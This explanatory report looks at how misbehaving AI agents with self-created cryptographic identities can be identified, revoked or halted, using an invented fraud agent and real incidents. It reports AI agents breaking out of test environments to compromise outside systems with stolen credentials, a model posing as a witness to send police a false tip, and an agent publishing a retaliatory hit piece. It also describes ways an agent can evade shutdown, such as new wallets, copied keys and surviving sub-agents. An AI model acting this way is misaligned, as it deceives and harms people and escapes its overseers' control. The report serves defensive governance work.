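# Revoking or Halting a Misbehaving AI Agent When No Central Authority Issues Its Identity

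## What it means to stop an agent that issued its own identity

An AI agent is a system in which a language model plans a step, carries it out through software tools such as a browser or a payment account, reads the result and plans again, with little human direction at each step. An agent's operator is the person or organisation that runs it and can normally stop it. Many agents work under accounts that a company issued and can close. Others use identities that they or their operators created with a cryptographic key, without needing anyone's permission, so there is no issuer to revoke them.

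When an agent starts doing harm and its operator is absent, unknown or unwilling to act, other people can still refuse to deal with it, remove it from directories, freeze its money or switch off the services it rents. Different parties take these actions separately, but people use the word "stopping" for all of them.

### Keys, identifiers and credentials

An agent with a self-created identity proves who it is with a key pair, two long numbers that software generates together in well under a second. The agent keeps the private key secret and shares the public key. It signs a message by using the private key to compute a short code that depends on both the message and the key. Anyone with only the public key can check the code but can't produce one. A relying party, meaning anyone who checks an agent's identity before dealing with it, can therefore send the agent a fresh random number to sign.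 A correct signature shows that whoever replied has the private key. An eavesdropper can't use a recording of the exchange to impersonate the agent later, because the next check will use a different number.

The agent's name can come from the same key. Duda, Korczynski and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Certifying Identity and Capability-Based Delegation for Autonomous AI Agents*, a draft for the body that writes the internet's technical standards, propose this construction:

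`SID = Context || base32(ripemd160(sha256(P)))`

P is the public key. SHA-256 and RIPEMD-160 are hash functions, which turn any input into a string of fixed length so that nobody can feasibly find a second input with the same result. Base32 writes the final 160 bits as 32 letters and digits, and Context records the type and size of the key. The agent presents this identifier and its public key, and the relying party repeats the calculation to check that they match, without involving a registrar. A stranger who has only the identifier still needs somewhere to look up the key, and Duda and colleagues suggest either the domain name system or a distributed file store.

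A decentralized identifier, or DID, standardizes the idea as a line of text such as `did:example:123456789abcdefghi`. The middle part names a DID method, the rules for creating, looking up, updating and deactivating identifiers of that kind. Looking up the DID returns a DID document, a file that typically lists the public keys. Whoever can change that file is the DID's controller. *Decentralized Identifiers (DIDs) v1.1* (Sporny, Longley and colleagues, 2026) includes "autonomous software" among the possible controllers, so an agent may hold the keys to its own identity with no person in between. One entity can have as many DIDs as it needs.

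With phone numbers, passport numbers and usernames, by contrast, an outside authority decides whom the identifier refers to and when to revoke it, as Sporny and colleagues point out. When the World Wide Web Consortium made DIDs an official web standard in July 2022, it compared the change to letting customers keep their mobile phone numbers when they switch carriers (W3C, 2022). The comparison slightly understates the change, because some phone company still connects a transferred number and could disconnect it, whereas many kinds of DID have no company that could do the same.

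Proof of identity shows a relying party that this is the same agent as last week, but not whether the agent is honest. To judge that, relying parties look to verifiable credentials, which are signed statements about somebody or something. An issuer signs the credential, a holder keeps it, and a verifier (the relying party again) checks the signature against the issuer's public key without having to contact the issuer. For example, a payment company might sign a statement that the agent with a certain DID belongs to a business whose papers the company has checked. *Verifiable Credentials Data Model v2.0* (Sporny, Longley and colleagues, 2025) states that a genuine credential can contain false claims, and that each verifier applies its own rules before relying on one.

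Credentials give outsiders some leverage over a self-created identity. An issuer can withdraw a credential it signed, for instance by marking it as revoked on a published status list, but it cannot withdraw the DID that the credential describes. Anyone with a key can issue credentials, including an agent that signs them for its own helpers.

Inside a company the arrangement is usually more orderly. South (2025), in *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, describes agents whose identities sit in a corporate directory alongside those of the staff, where administrators grant and remove permissions centrally. Saucier, in *First-Class Identity for Digital Actors*, a position paper for the Decentralized Identity Foundation, objects that such an account belongs to the platform that issued it. An agent that works on two platforms becomes two unrelated accounts,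 often with nothing in the logs to connect them. Saucier prefers to give each agent a portable identity of its own, with explicit and revocable grants of authority attached. This is reasonable and would make honest agents easier to hold to account, but it gives up the one party that could have closed a misbehaving agent's account.

### Who has the standing to order a stop

How much this matters depends on where the agent operates. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, August 2026), which the Gradient Institute wrote for Australia's industry department, sorts deployments into three tiers by the least governance that any two of their agents share. Under singular governance, one organisation runs every agent. Under federated governance, several organisations run their own agents under agreed rules for a shared environment, such as a marketplace. In open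 environments, agents meet over public infrastructure with no governing body above them, and any common rules apply only to the parties that voluntarily adopt them.

An organisation that runs every agent can, in principle, shut down every agent. Even in that setting, Reid and colleagues describe a failure in which someone terminates a supervising agent but the sub-agents it started keep running unnoticed. In a marketplace, the members can agree to expel an agent, but the member that runs it decides whether to switch off its program. Reid and colleagues conclude that in open environments no central party has the standing to require agents to carry identities or to enforce a shutdown across deployments.

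Commercial platforms can issue identifiers to their own agents, but they have no reason to issue them to agents they do not control, and a privately hosted agent has no comparable issuer. An agent that creates its own identity can also escape a bad record by presenting itself as a different agent at the next encounter. Reid and colleagues regard DIDs and verifiable credentials as mature standards, but they find no issuer whose statements about an agent would be trusted nearly everywhere.

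The claim is only about authority over the whole population of agents. A hosting company has complete authority over its own servers, even in an open environment. Nearly everything an agent uses belongs to someone who can usually cut off the agent's access.

*The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) surveyed forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam and found binding requirements about stopping in only seven. None fully specified how to coordinate an interruption, what evidence to preserve, or when the system may restart. Perez also had two language models from different laboratories code some 1,400 incidents of AI harm. Of the 1,213 that remained in the analysis, roughly 80 percent showed no stop. That percentage is only a loose guide to how often an agent that issued its own identity would go unstopped, because the incidents cover many kinds of AI systems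 and a report can easily leave out a quiet shutdown.

Perez looked at cases where a system could have been stopped but wasn't, and asked what had been missing. For informational, economic and societal harms, it was mostly the legal or institutional power to stop the system, while for physical harms and agentic systems it was mostly the technical means. An agent that cheats people out of money falls into both groups, because it is an agentic system that causes economic harm.

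### An invented case: Pomelo

Pomelo is an imaginary agent that sells discounted hotel rooms. For some months it sold real ones. Now it takes customers' money, sends them made-up confirmation numbers and books nothing. It has:

- a DID, which it generated for itself the first time it ran;
- an entry in a public registry where other agents look for business partners;
- a wallet holding 50,000 dollars in stablecoins, which are blockchain tokens whose issuer aims to keep each one worth a dollar;
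- a rented server, on which its program runs;
- a hosted language model, which it reaches over the internet and which does its planning;
- a domain name, where customers find its booking page;
- two sub-agents, one answering customers and one collecting payments, each with a credential that Pomelo signed and that expires after 24 hours.

Some open-source software already creates a blockchain wallet for an agent the first time it starts. The Ethereum project's page *AI agents* describes ERC-8004, a standard for keeping registries of agents on the blockchain.

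Pomelo's customers do not know who is behind it, and it may be more than one party. Saucier warns against lumping everyone together as "the user", because one party can control an agent's DID while another runs the agent and a third benefits from it.

### Five results, and the gaps between them

For Pomelo, "stopped" could mean any of the following.

| Result | What it looks like | Who brings it about |
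|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Booking sites and payment companies reject Pomelo's credentials | Each relying party, often after an issuer revokes |
| Delisting | A search for booking agents no longer turns Pomelo up | Whoever runs the registry, or the search services built on it |
| Freeze | The 50,000 dollars cannot move | The stablecoin's issuer, if the token allows it |
| Loss of services | The server, the model or the domain name goes dead | The hosting company, the model company, the domain registrar |
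| Halt | The program no longer runs on any machine | The operator, or whoever controls each machine |

An agent can be in almost any combination of the states in the table, so reaching one does not necessarily bring the next one closer.

Even when verifiers refuse an agent, a registry's own records of it remain, because revoking a credential does not change them. South makes the same distinction for company directories, where an administrator who only revokes an agent's session may leave its registration and trust relationships in place. Refusal is also inconsistent, since every verifier applies its own rules. The people Pomelo is cheating see a web page with a price, and most of them will never check a credential.

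Delisting an agent does not freeze its funds. Moving stablecoins requires a signature from the wallet's private key and does not involve the agent registry. Customers who already have the agent's web address can also keep paying it.

A freeze covers the tokens at a particular address. Pomelo may have paid for its server until the end of the month, and it can create a new wallet by generating another key pair. Its sub-agent can then give customers the new address, so the fraud continues, although Pomelo loses whatever was in the old wallet.

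The effect of withdrawing a service depends on the service. If the agent loses its domain name, customers who type the address get an error, but the program keeps running. If it loses the hosted model, it can no longer plan, but a scheduled job that needs no planning, such as an hourly transfer out of the wallet, can still run. Removing the server ends the program there. If a backup on another machine had the same private key, relying parties could not distinguish it from the original agent.

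A similar gap appeared in July 2026, when about 700 OpenAI agents that had broken out of a test environment compromised the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Perez recounts that Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from. OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. During those days, Hugging Face could defend its own systems but did not know whom to ask to halt the agents.

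Actions that an agent has started can still finish after the agent is completely halted. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes a case in which an agent's task places a message in a queue and makes a reservation with an outside provider. The person in charge then cancels the task and receives confirmation, revokes the agent's access token, and watches its process exit. But the queue has already accepted the message, and a worker program on another machine can still turn the reservation into a finished transaction. In Pomelo's case, that might be a batch of card charges due to go through tomorrow morning. Sub-agents running on other machines also survive the halt, and their credentials stay valid for up to 24 hours because a relying party can check them without contacting Pomelo.

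Halting the agent leaves its registry entry, wallet and DID in place, and anyone with a copy of its program and private key can start it again.

Whoever controls the whole environment can design it so that some of these results happen together. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) gives the example of OpenShell, NVIDIA's software for running agents in a sealed-off sandbox. Restarting the sandbox issues fresh credentials and invalidates the old ones, and deleting it prevents a frozen agent from resuming. The paper itself proposes a contract under which revoking an agent's authority invalidates every credential derived from that authority, including those of sub-agents, whether or not the agent cooperates. This would settle who was entitled to do what, which matters a great deal in a later lawsuit. It seems much less helpful against Pomelo, whose operator has presumably signed no such contract and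 has no wish to revoke anything.

Zhu and Wang try to close the gap at the receiving end. In their protocol, a central ledger first marks the agent's original grant of authority as retired, so nobody can issue anything new under it. Each outside provider then installs a "fence", a rule that rejects any later action resting on the retired grant. Finally, the providers account for every message in transit between them. The verdict is "quiescent", "not quiescent", or "indeterminate". Missing evidence always yields "indeterminate", and a timeout never counts as success.

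The tests used a small suite of simulated cases with no real providers attached. Two runs that relied on cancellation alone, and one that only retired the grant in the ledger, let the same kind of late action through. Two runs that added the fence blocked it, as did a run with a restart and another with a leftover process. So the fence is what stops late actions, at least in simulation. It also lets a worker program that serves a second, legitimate client carry on under that client's authority, whereas shutting down everything Pomelo had touched would stop that client's work too.

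The protocol needs a ledger of who granted what, and providers that will install fences and answer questions about them. A provider that supplies no usable evidence cannot count towards a positive verdict. No shared ledger records what Pomelo passed on to its sub-agents, and its hosting company, model company and stablecoin issuer may not know of one another. If Pomelo stopped showing any activity, an outside observer applying Zhu and Wang's standard would have to call the result indeterminate.

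## Identifying the agent and who is able to stop it

A customer cheated by Pomelo starts with only the web address of the booking page, the wallet address that received the money, and a confirmation number that the hotel has no record of. The customer has to link the fraud to an identifier, such as a domain name, a wallet or a DID, and then find the people who can stop the agent using it.

Either step can fail on its own. The wallet might belong to Pomelo, or to someone who copied its booking page and changed the payment address. If Pomelo's registry entry lists the same wallet and is signed with Pomelo's key, that is fairly strong evidence that the wallet is Pomelo's. Even then, the entry doesn't have to identify who rents the server.

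### Who holds the traces, and what they can cut

Most of the parties that an agent depends on keep some record of it, and each can cut off something different.

| Party | Traces of the agent | What the party can cut |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Payments, logins and instructions to the agent, mostly in other companies' records | The program, on every machine the operator controls |
| Model provider | Private account and billing records, and often logs of requests | The account's access to the model |
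| Hosting company | The server's network address, often public; privately, the customer's account | The server and the program on it |
| Domain registrar | A public record naming the registrar; privately, the customer's contact and payment details | The domain name |
| Stablecoin issuer | Every transfer, in public on the blockchain; a name only for customers it has dealt with directly | The tokens at an address, if the token allows it |
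| Registry | The agent's entry, with its identifier and often a web address or wallet | The listing, or its place in search results |
| Platform where the agent acts | Public posts or trades; privately, sign-up details and login addresses | The account on that platform |

The public traces mostly identify a company, not its customer. Anyone can find Pomelo's registrar in a minute, and its hosting company nearly as fast unless the site uses a delivery network that hides the server's address. Learning the customer's name requires the company's cooperation or a court order. The name matters less for stopping an agent than for suing its operator, since a registrar can switch off a domain name without knowing who really bought it.

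The model provider is harder to find. Pomelo's victims see only its text, which could have come from any of a dozen models, so they don't know which company to write to. The operator knows which provider it is, and the hosting company may be able to see which outside services Pomelo's server contacts.

### Four cases, and how long they took

In February 2026, an agent calling itself MJ Rathbun submitted a code change to matplotlib, a widely used charting library. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected it because the project requires a human to take part in each contribution. The agent then researched Shambaugh and published a blog post accusing him of prejudice and insecurity. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh asked whoever had deployed the agent to contact him, anonymously if they liked.

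Willison (2026), in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, used the crustacean emoji on the agent's profile, among other clues, to identify its software as probably OpenClaw, a free program people run on their own computers. This did little to identify the owner, because anyone can install OpenClaw without registering. Days later, Shambaugh reported that the agent was still active on GitHub, the site where matplotlib's developers work, and that nobody had claimed it.

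The operator came forward six days after the attack but remained anonymous. According to Shambaugh's account, reprinted in the AI Incident Database as *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), the operator had switched between models from several providers, so no single company could see everything the agent did. Shambaugh asked the operator to shut the agent down, and its GitHub account became inactive. He also asked GitHub not to delete the account, to preserve the evidence.

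Shambaugh had written that finding out whose computer such an agent runs on is impossible in practice, and for him it was. But GitHub could have suspended the account on any of those six days without knowing the operator's name. That would have stopped the code submissions, but the program would have kept running.

Identifying the owners of many agents at once is harder still. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, had more than 1.5 million agents, but security researchers could identify only about 17,000 human principals, the people on whose behalf the agents act. Reid and colleagues treat this as evidence that people were fabricating identities. If those 17,000 people were behind every account, they would have averaged about 88 agents each. But the researchers may have failed to find other principals. According to Shambaugh, joining required only an unverified account on the social network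 X, so there was little to check. He also cites a Tsinghua University estimate that people posing as bots produced 54 percent of the activity, so an investigator could not assume that an AI agent was running a given account.

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems. The victim and the agents' operator were both large technology companies, and both wanted to find out who was responsible. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July while the culprit was still unknown, describes how the company used AI to reconstruct the attack from more than 17,000 logged events and reported it to law enforcement.

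The next day OpenAI, as a worried customer, asked Hugging Face whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. According to OpenAI's technical report, a monitoring tool flagged unusual, apparently unrelated activity on OpenAI's research network on 19 July. While investigating, staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had left in an outside storage account. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face again on 20 July. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the same credentials, and its investigation had found the same storage account and the name of an OpenAI server. Nine days after the compromise began, the two companies had matched their evidence.

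OpenAI then stopped the active test runs, and by 23 July it reported that it had shut down all workloads using that family of models. It later found another version still running with little traffic, and shut that down on 29 July. An operator with full control of its machines and strong reason to hurry had needed nine days to find everything it had to switch off. It had also passed up an earlier chance to act on 27 June, when staff traced an alert to the same kind of test and advised that there was no need to stop the run.

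The Philadelphia police did not know they were dealing with an agent. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that on 18 July, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent them a false tip about an unsolved homicide while generating and performing example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. The model wrote as a witness who recalled seeing someone near the scene. The tip was flagged as spam and went no further, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). The police department called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". Anthropic reported it publicly on 9 October, 83 days after it was sent.

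The police had nothing to trace, because a web form collects the same few lines of text from a person and from an agent. Anthropic had logs, but they could help only if someone searched the right ones. It had scanned about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which its models had broken into outside systems, and reported three on 30 July. It found a fourth in August, seven months after the event, because the original scan had missed a set of transcripts. *Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage* (Chan Ho-Him, 2026) notes that two of the three companies in the July disclosure had not noticed the break-ins.

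### What a signature proves

An agent that signs its messages leaves better evidence than an anonymous web form, but a valid signature shows only that someone used the agent's private key, not who used it or why. Suppose a payment request bearing Pomelo's signature directs a customer's money to an unfamiliar wallet. The signature would be valid whether Pomelo's program produced the request as its operator intended, the operator signed it by hand, a thief signed it with a key copied from the server, or Pomelo followed instructions that a stranger had hidden on a web page, without its operator's knowledge.

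Shambaugh wanted to know whether a person claiming to run MJ Rathbun was telling the truth. In a post reprinted by the AI Incident Database, he asked any claimant to send him a unique key and then post the same key from one of the agent's accounts. Doing so would prove that the claimant controlled an account, which is a good reason to send them a shutdown request, but it would not prove that they had ordered the attack.

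Shambaugh looked at when the agent had been active to judge whether a human had directed the attack. The agent had worked for 59 hours, day and night, and published the attack eight hours in, which suggests a program running by itself. He estimated a 75 percent chance that the agent had acted without the operator's direction, a 20 percent chance that the operator had directed or approved the attack, and a 5 percent chance that a human had pretended to be an AI. These are the estimates of one person, who was the target of the attack. This uncertainty would not have been a reason for GitHub to wait, because suspending the account would have stopped further posts from it in all three cases.

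### How an innocent party gets the blame

Stolen and borrowed credentials point investigators to a specific wrong person. The agents that attacked Hugging Face used credentials that its users had accidentally exposed on the internet. They kept files in an account belonging to a customer of another company and relayed traffic through software that a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company, had left open to the public. OpenAI (2026) counted four such accounts, on four services, in that incident. An investigator who traced the attack to one of them would have found a customer whose only mistake was leaving a password or a program exposed.

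*OpenAI's rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* (Nolan, 2026) describes a similar pattern. Independent researchers found agents, seemingly OpenAI's, that had searched the web for other people's access keys and used them to collect data from an FBI crime-statistics site. The requests would have appeared to come from the people to whom the site had issued the keys. One of those keys then turned up in a public log at Vanderbilt University, where anyone else could have copied it.

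A rival could frame Pomelo in the same way. If Pomelo keeps its private key on a rented server, someone who breaks into the server can sign anything as Pomelo. On a platform that does not check names, the rival could misbehave in public without the key by opening an account called Pomelo. The rival could also invent many complainants, which is easy when anyone can create as many identities as they like.

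Several checks can help an honest agent clear itself. It can sign a fresh number to show that the account under suspicion uses a different key. Its hosting company's logs may show that its server never contacted the victim. A search may turn up its key on a public web page, which makes theft plausible. None of these checks is conclusive, and a guilty operator could publish its own key afterwards and claim it was stolen. A useful test is to ask the operator to accept a block on the old key and a freeze on any money that passed through it, since someone whose key really was stolen should want both.

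### Suspending first

Evidence usually arrives in pieces, so the choice between suspension (temporary) and revocation (permanent) depends on how sure the relying party or issuer is. Suppose a three-day inquiry into Pomelo is about to begin. If the accusation is true, Pomelo will cheat customers out of $12,000 during the inquiry unless someone intervenes. If it is false, a suspension will cost an honest business $1,500 in lost sales, while a revocation will cost it $40,000 because it will lose its credentials and the reputation attached to them.

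Let *p* be the probability that the accusation is true. Suspension does more good than harm when 12,000*p* > 1,500(1 − *p*), that is, when *p* is above about 11 percent. Revocation requires 12,000*p* > 40,000(1 − *p*), so *p* must be above about 77 percent for those three days alone to justify it. The figures are invented, but the gap between the thresholds will be large whenever a mistaken suspension is easy to undo. A low threshold also makes suspension attractive to anyone trying to frame a competitor, so suspensions should expire unless the accuser or the issuer produces more evidence.

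What to revoke also depends on the cause of the harm. If a thief has copied the key, revoking it and letting the owner move their credentials to a new key solves the problem. If the agent itself is at fault, a new key would let the same program keep operating, so issuers also need to withdraw its credentials and delegated authority. An exposed password needs replacing immediately even if its owner is blameless, since anyone may be using it. Hugging Face replaced the affected credentials before it knew who the attacker was, and banning the users they belonged to would have punished the wrong people.

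### Tying agents to someone accountable

The most direct remedy is to bind each agent to a person who is responsible for it. Reid and colleagues describe an identity system in which proof of personhood would limit each human to one root credential, from which all of that person's agents would derive theirs. The system would then let relying parties see which agents belong to the same principal. On Moltbook, this would have shown whether a thousand apparently independent accounts had one owner.

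Payment cards already come close to tying agents to accountable people. Mastercard's Agent Pay, launched in Australia in January 2026, lets the merchant and the banks on both sides recognise that an agent made a purchase, and each agent has a cardholder behind it. Outside such systems, Reid and colleagues note that checks on personhood often rely on state documents, phone numbers or credit cards, and do not scale easily. A determined fraudster can also pay somebody else to sign up. Joining is voluntary, so it is up to platforms to refuse agents that have no accountable principal. Shambaugh wants governments to make platforms do this and to set rules on operator liability.

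Web Bot Auth, a method for automated visitors to identify themselves to websites, requires less. The operator publishes a public key in a directory on its own domain, and its agent signs each web request with the matching private key. The website fetches the public key and checks the signature to confirm which domain's operator vouches for the visitor. If Anthropic had signed its test traffic this way and the Philadelphia police website had checked the signatures, the site could have rejected the tip or the police could have contacted Anthropic the same day.

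An agent trying to avoid identification will omit the signature. Its requests will then look like those from ordinary browsers, which are also unsigned, so a site that refuses unsigned requests would turn away the public too. Fraudsters can also register domains, so a signature from a newly registered domain gives a site little reason to trust the agent. Web Bot Auth is mainly useful for finding the operators of agents that misbehave by accident, and the laboratory cases suggest there are quite a few of these agents.

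*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan et al., 2024) proposes a more detailed identifier for each running instance of an AI system, linked to information such as its safety certifications and past incidents. The proposal is partly meant to address the problem that nobody may know whom to contact to shut down a malfunctioning system. Thousands of sessions might share a company-wide signing key, but an instance ID could let an outsider report a particular session to the company running it, which could then stop that session without interrupting the rest. But somebody has to assign the ID and keep its records accurate, and Pomelo's operator would be unlikely to volunteer a shutdown contact.

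Sharing evidence about incidents works even when the agent has no ID. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI and Hugging Face found a common culprit by comparing credentials, a storage account and a server name. Reid and colleagues suggest that organisations agree in advance to share such signals. If the two companies had compared evidence automatically, they might have found the match sooner, although OpenAI would first have had to notice what its agents were doing.

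Public registers are more useful to people who study patterns of harm than to people who must respond to an incident. For example, the OECD's entry *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) summarises Anthropic's earlier break-ins and explains why they count as an AI incident. A hosting company that must quickly decide whether to disconnect a server needs network addresses, times and key fingerprints, and it needs to know how far to trust the person supplying them. Unproven accusations can spread through a shared list as fast as facts, so entries need a named source and a way for the accused to reply.

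### The privacy objection

Binding agents to people would expose a great deal about those people. If an agent that books travel, orders medicine and reads the news for its owner had a permanent identifier, websites could link their records of what it did. Whistleblowers and dissidents have good reasons to use agents that nobody can trace to them. A mob could also target an operator who has been identified. Shambaugh found clues to the location and demographic of MJ Rathbun's operator but kept them to himself because he did not think a witch hunt would help.

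One reply is to record owners' identities without publishing them. A trusted party could check the owner's identity, give the agent a pseudonym, and disclose the owner's name only under a legal order. Domain name registration works roughly like this. Since European data protection law took effect in 2018, registrars have kept most customers' personal details out of the public record, but they still hold them and can disclose them in response to a justified request. But the trusted party becomes a target for hackers and for governments that want to identify their critics. Registrars have also found that some customers give false details.

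Cryptography can keep the trusted party from seeing what people do. An owner could prove "I am one person, and I have not registered here before" without revealing a name, and use a different pseudonym on every site so that sites cannot link their records. This would stop a person from flooding one site with thousands of agents. But if nobody can connect the pseudonym to the owner, nobody can contact the owner when the agent goes wrong. Designers have to decide how much anonymity to trade for the ability to identify owners in court.

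The requirement could also be limited to agents that can do serious damage. Chan and co-authors thought IDs were most warranted for systems that make financial transactions or contact real people. That limit would cover Pomelo but not a private research assistant. It seems sensible, although MJ Rathbun was only a coding assistant until it published its attack.

Stopping an agent also requires less information than punishing its owner. MJ Rathbun's operator never gave a name, but the agent's account went quiet after Shambaugh asked for a shutdown. For cases like that, it would be enough to have a contact address that forwards messages to the anonymous operator and a rule that platforms suspend the agent if nobody answers within, say, a day. Pomelo's operator would ignore the message, and a day later the booking sites could suspend Pomelo without learning who ran it. Pomelo's customers would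 still need the operator's name to get their money back.

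## Revoking an agent's keys, credentials and delegated powers

Suppose a payment company has signed a credential vouching for Pomelo, and several booking sites deal with Pomelo because of it. When the fraud is discovered, the company can withdraw its credential, but not Pomelo's DID or the credentials Pomelo signed for its two sub-agents. A registry could suspend Pomelo's entry, but that wouldn't invalidate any of these credentials.

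The right to revoke a key, credential or delegated power normally belongs to whoever holds the key that created it. This works well when a thief has stolen an honest agent's key, but badly when the agent itself is misbehaving, because the agent misusing the identity is then the one entitled to deactivate it.

### Who can deactivate a DID

The rules depend on the DID method. The simplest is did:key, in which the identifier is just the public key written out as text. Software calculates the DID document directly from the identifier instead of looking up a file. W3C CCG, the World Wide Web Consortium's community group for credentials, provides no way to update or deactivate a did:key, because no registry stores it. If a thief copies the private key, the rightful owner can't deactivate the identifier. The group strongly discourages using a did:key for interactions that last weeks or months, and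 recommends long-lived use only where hardware reliably protects the private key. Pomelo has traded for months. If it has a did:key, a remorseful operator could erase the private key, but nobody else could be sure that no copy survived.

With did:web, the DID document is a file on a website, so `did:web:pomelo.example` leads to a file at the domain pomelo.example. Nelson, in *Decentralized Identity*, a survey of ten methods for the Decentralized Identity Foundation, explains that deleting such a DID means removing the file or otherwise making it unavailable. The hosting company or the domain registrar could therefore do it without Pomelo's key. This is useful for stopping a misbehaving agent, though people who want identities free of outside control see it as a defect. But a relying party can't easily tell a deliberate removal from a server failure, and someone who later buys the domain could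 publish a new key under the old name.

Ledger-based methods record DIDs on a blockchain or a similar shared database, which accepts a change only with the right signature. The required signature varies by method. The Decentralized Identity Foundation's *Sidetree v1.0.1* assigns deactivation to a recovery key, separate from the key for routine updates. cheqd, a blockchain network for identity, requires signatures from all the keys in the current DID document, so an agent that holds one of them can block its own deactivation. In did:btcr2, which relies on Bitcoin, the controller announces an update that permanently marks the document as deactivated, according to dcdpr's *Class* documentation. Outsiders can see on the ledger that a DID has been deactivated, but they can't deactivate it themselves.

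An operator can make revocation easier by keeping the most powerful key away from the agent. *AgentDID* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proposes an identity system in which each agent has an operational key for everyday signing, and only a separate administrative key can change the DID document. An operator who stores the administrative key elsewhere can remove the operational key without the agent's cooperation. Pomelo generated its own DID, so both keys may be on the same server, and its operator presumably wouldn't use the administrative key against it.

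Removing a key doesn't cancel what it signed earlier, so, as Nelson points out, someone who finds a revoked key can sign a statement and backdate it. To accept an old signature safely, a relying party needs to know which version of the DID document the signer was using. It also needs outside evidence, such as a blockchain record, that the signature was made after that version took effect and before the next one replaced it. Without such evidence, a deactivated Pomelo could keep producing backdated booking confirmations indefinitely.

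### How a status list works

Credentials are easier to withdraw than DIDs because the signer can publish a list of those it has revoked. *Bitstring Status List v1.0* (Longley, Sporny and Steele, 2025) is the World Wide Web Consortium's standard for doing this. The list is a long string of bits, one for each credential. For Pomelo, it would work as follows.

1. When the payment company signs Pomelo's credential, it picks a random position in the string, say 94,567. It writes this position and the web address of the list into the credential.
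2. To revoke the credential, the company changes bit 94,567 from 0 to 1. It then compresses the string, signs it and publishes it at the same address.
3. A booking site that receives the credential checks the company's signature and the expiry date. It downloads the list and checks the signature on that too.
4. The site decompresses the string and reads bit 94,567. If the bit is 1, the site refuses Pomelo.

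Revocation is irreversible under the standard. Suspension uses a separate bit, which the issuer can set back to 0. A credential can have both a revocation bit and a suspension bit.

The string has at least 131,072 positions, even if the issuer has only a few customers. It takes up 16 kilobytes, but since nearly all the bits are normally 0, compression reduces it to a few hundred bytes. The large minimum protects privacy. If every credential had its own status page, the issuer could see who was checking which credential and when. Longley and colleagues give the example of a driver's licence, whose issuer could learn that its owner had just walked into a bar. A payment company could likewise learn which booking sites each of its customers was negotiating with. When all the credentials share one list, the issuer can tell from a download only that somebody is interested in one of them.

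The protection is weaker if most of the 131,072 positions are empty. A company that has issued only forty credentials knows that the site is asking about one of those forty. Longley and colleagues recommend assigning positions at random so that outsiders can't infer how many credentials exist or which are recent, and distributing the list in ways that don't record who fetched it.

An agent can also hand over the signed list itself, a practice called stapling, so the booking site doesn't have to contact the issuer. Pomelo would have reason to staple yesterday's list. Its signature would still be genuine, so a careful site has to set a maximum age and reject older lists.

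The standard by Longley and colleagues allows one party to issue a credential and another to publish its status list, for technical, legal, institutional or political reasons. This may be the standard's most useful provision in an open environment. Several payment companies could, for example, appoint one fraud-response office with staff on duty at night to publish their lists. They would have to arrange this before issuing the credentials, since each credential contains the address of its list.

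Nobody can search a status list for Pomelo, because the list contains no DIDs and only a bit's position links it to a credential. If three companies have issued credentials to Pomelo, each has to find out about the fraud and change the bit for its own credential.

### Expiry, accumulators and live checks

An issuer that doesn't want to run a revocation list can sign credentials that expire quickly and stop renewing them when an agent misbehaves. Website certificate lifetimes have been getting shorter for similar reasons. Reid and colleagues object that frequent reissuing works badly for long-running agents. An agent that works for weeks must keep contacting its issuer, and if the issuer's server is down at renewal time, even a well-behaved agent loses its credential.

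A cryptographic accumulator compresses the whole set of valid credentials into one number. Each agent also keeps a second number, its witness, which proves that its credential is still in the set. In one common design, the issuer multiplies two large secret primes to get *N*, picks a starting number *g*, and assigns a prime to every credential. Take three credentials with the primes 3, 5 and 7, which are much smaller than real ones. The issuer publishes

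`A = g^(3 × 5 × 7) = g^105 (mod N)`

The agent with prime 3 has the witness `g^35`. A relying party cubes this, gets `g^105`, and accepts. To revoke the credential with prime 5, the issuer publishes a new value, `g^21`. The revoked agent would now need a number whose fifth power is `g^21`, and nobody knows a practical way to find one without the secret factors of *N*. The honest agent's old witness no longer works either, but the agent can compute a new one from public information by squaring the new value and dividing by its old witness: `g^42 / g^35 = g^7`. Cubing this gives `g^21`, which matches the published value.

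An agent can prove it has a working witness without revealing its prime, so two booking sites can't tell that they are dealing with the same credential. But each revocation forces every other agent to update its witness, which is partly why Longley and colleagues chose a bit string instead. A relying party also needs the latest published value. If it has last week's, it will accept last week's witness from an agent whose credential has since been revoked.

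Xu and colleagues instead test the agent live at the start of each interaction. To prove its identity, the agent signs a fresh random number and sends its credentials. The relying party looks up the agent's public key on the blockchain and checks the signature, each credential's issuer and expiry date, and whether the credentials belong to this agent. The agent then does a small task, such as summarising a passage, fetching today's date and computing a hash of the text, to show that it is running and can use its tools. Finally, both sides compare hashes of their conversation so far to check that the agent hasn't lost track of it. In their tests, the identity check took about 6.5 seconds and the whole procedure about 13.5 seconds, with little change as the number of simultaneous pairs rose from one to fifty.

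A live check can detect a deactivated DID if the lookup is fresh, but the prototype keeps some lookups in memory to save time. The steps that Xu and colleagues list also don't include checking a status list, so a credential that the issuer revoked on Monday would still pass on Tuesday if it didn't expire until Friday. Pomelo would also pass the small task, because a dishonest agent can summarise a paragraph as well as an honest one. It makes sense to use both the random number, to prove which agent is responding, and the status list, to show whether the issuer still vouches for it.

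### How long a revoked agent remains acceptable

Suppose Pomelo makes its first fraudulent sale at noon. Someone detects the fraud 40 minutes later, and the payment company takes another 20 minutes to decide to revoke. The company publishes its status list hourly, and booking sites keep a downloaded copy for up to 15 minutes.

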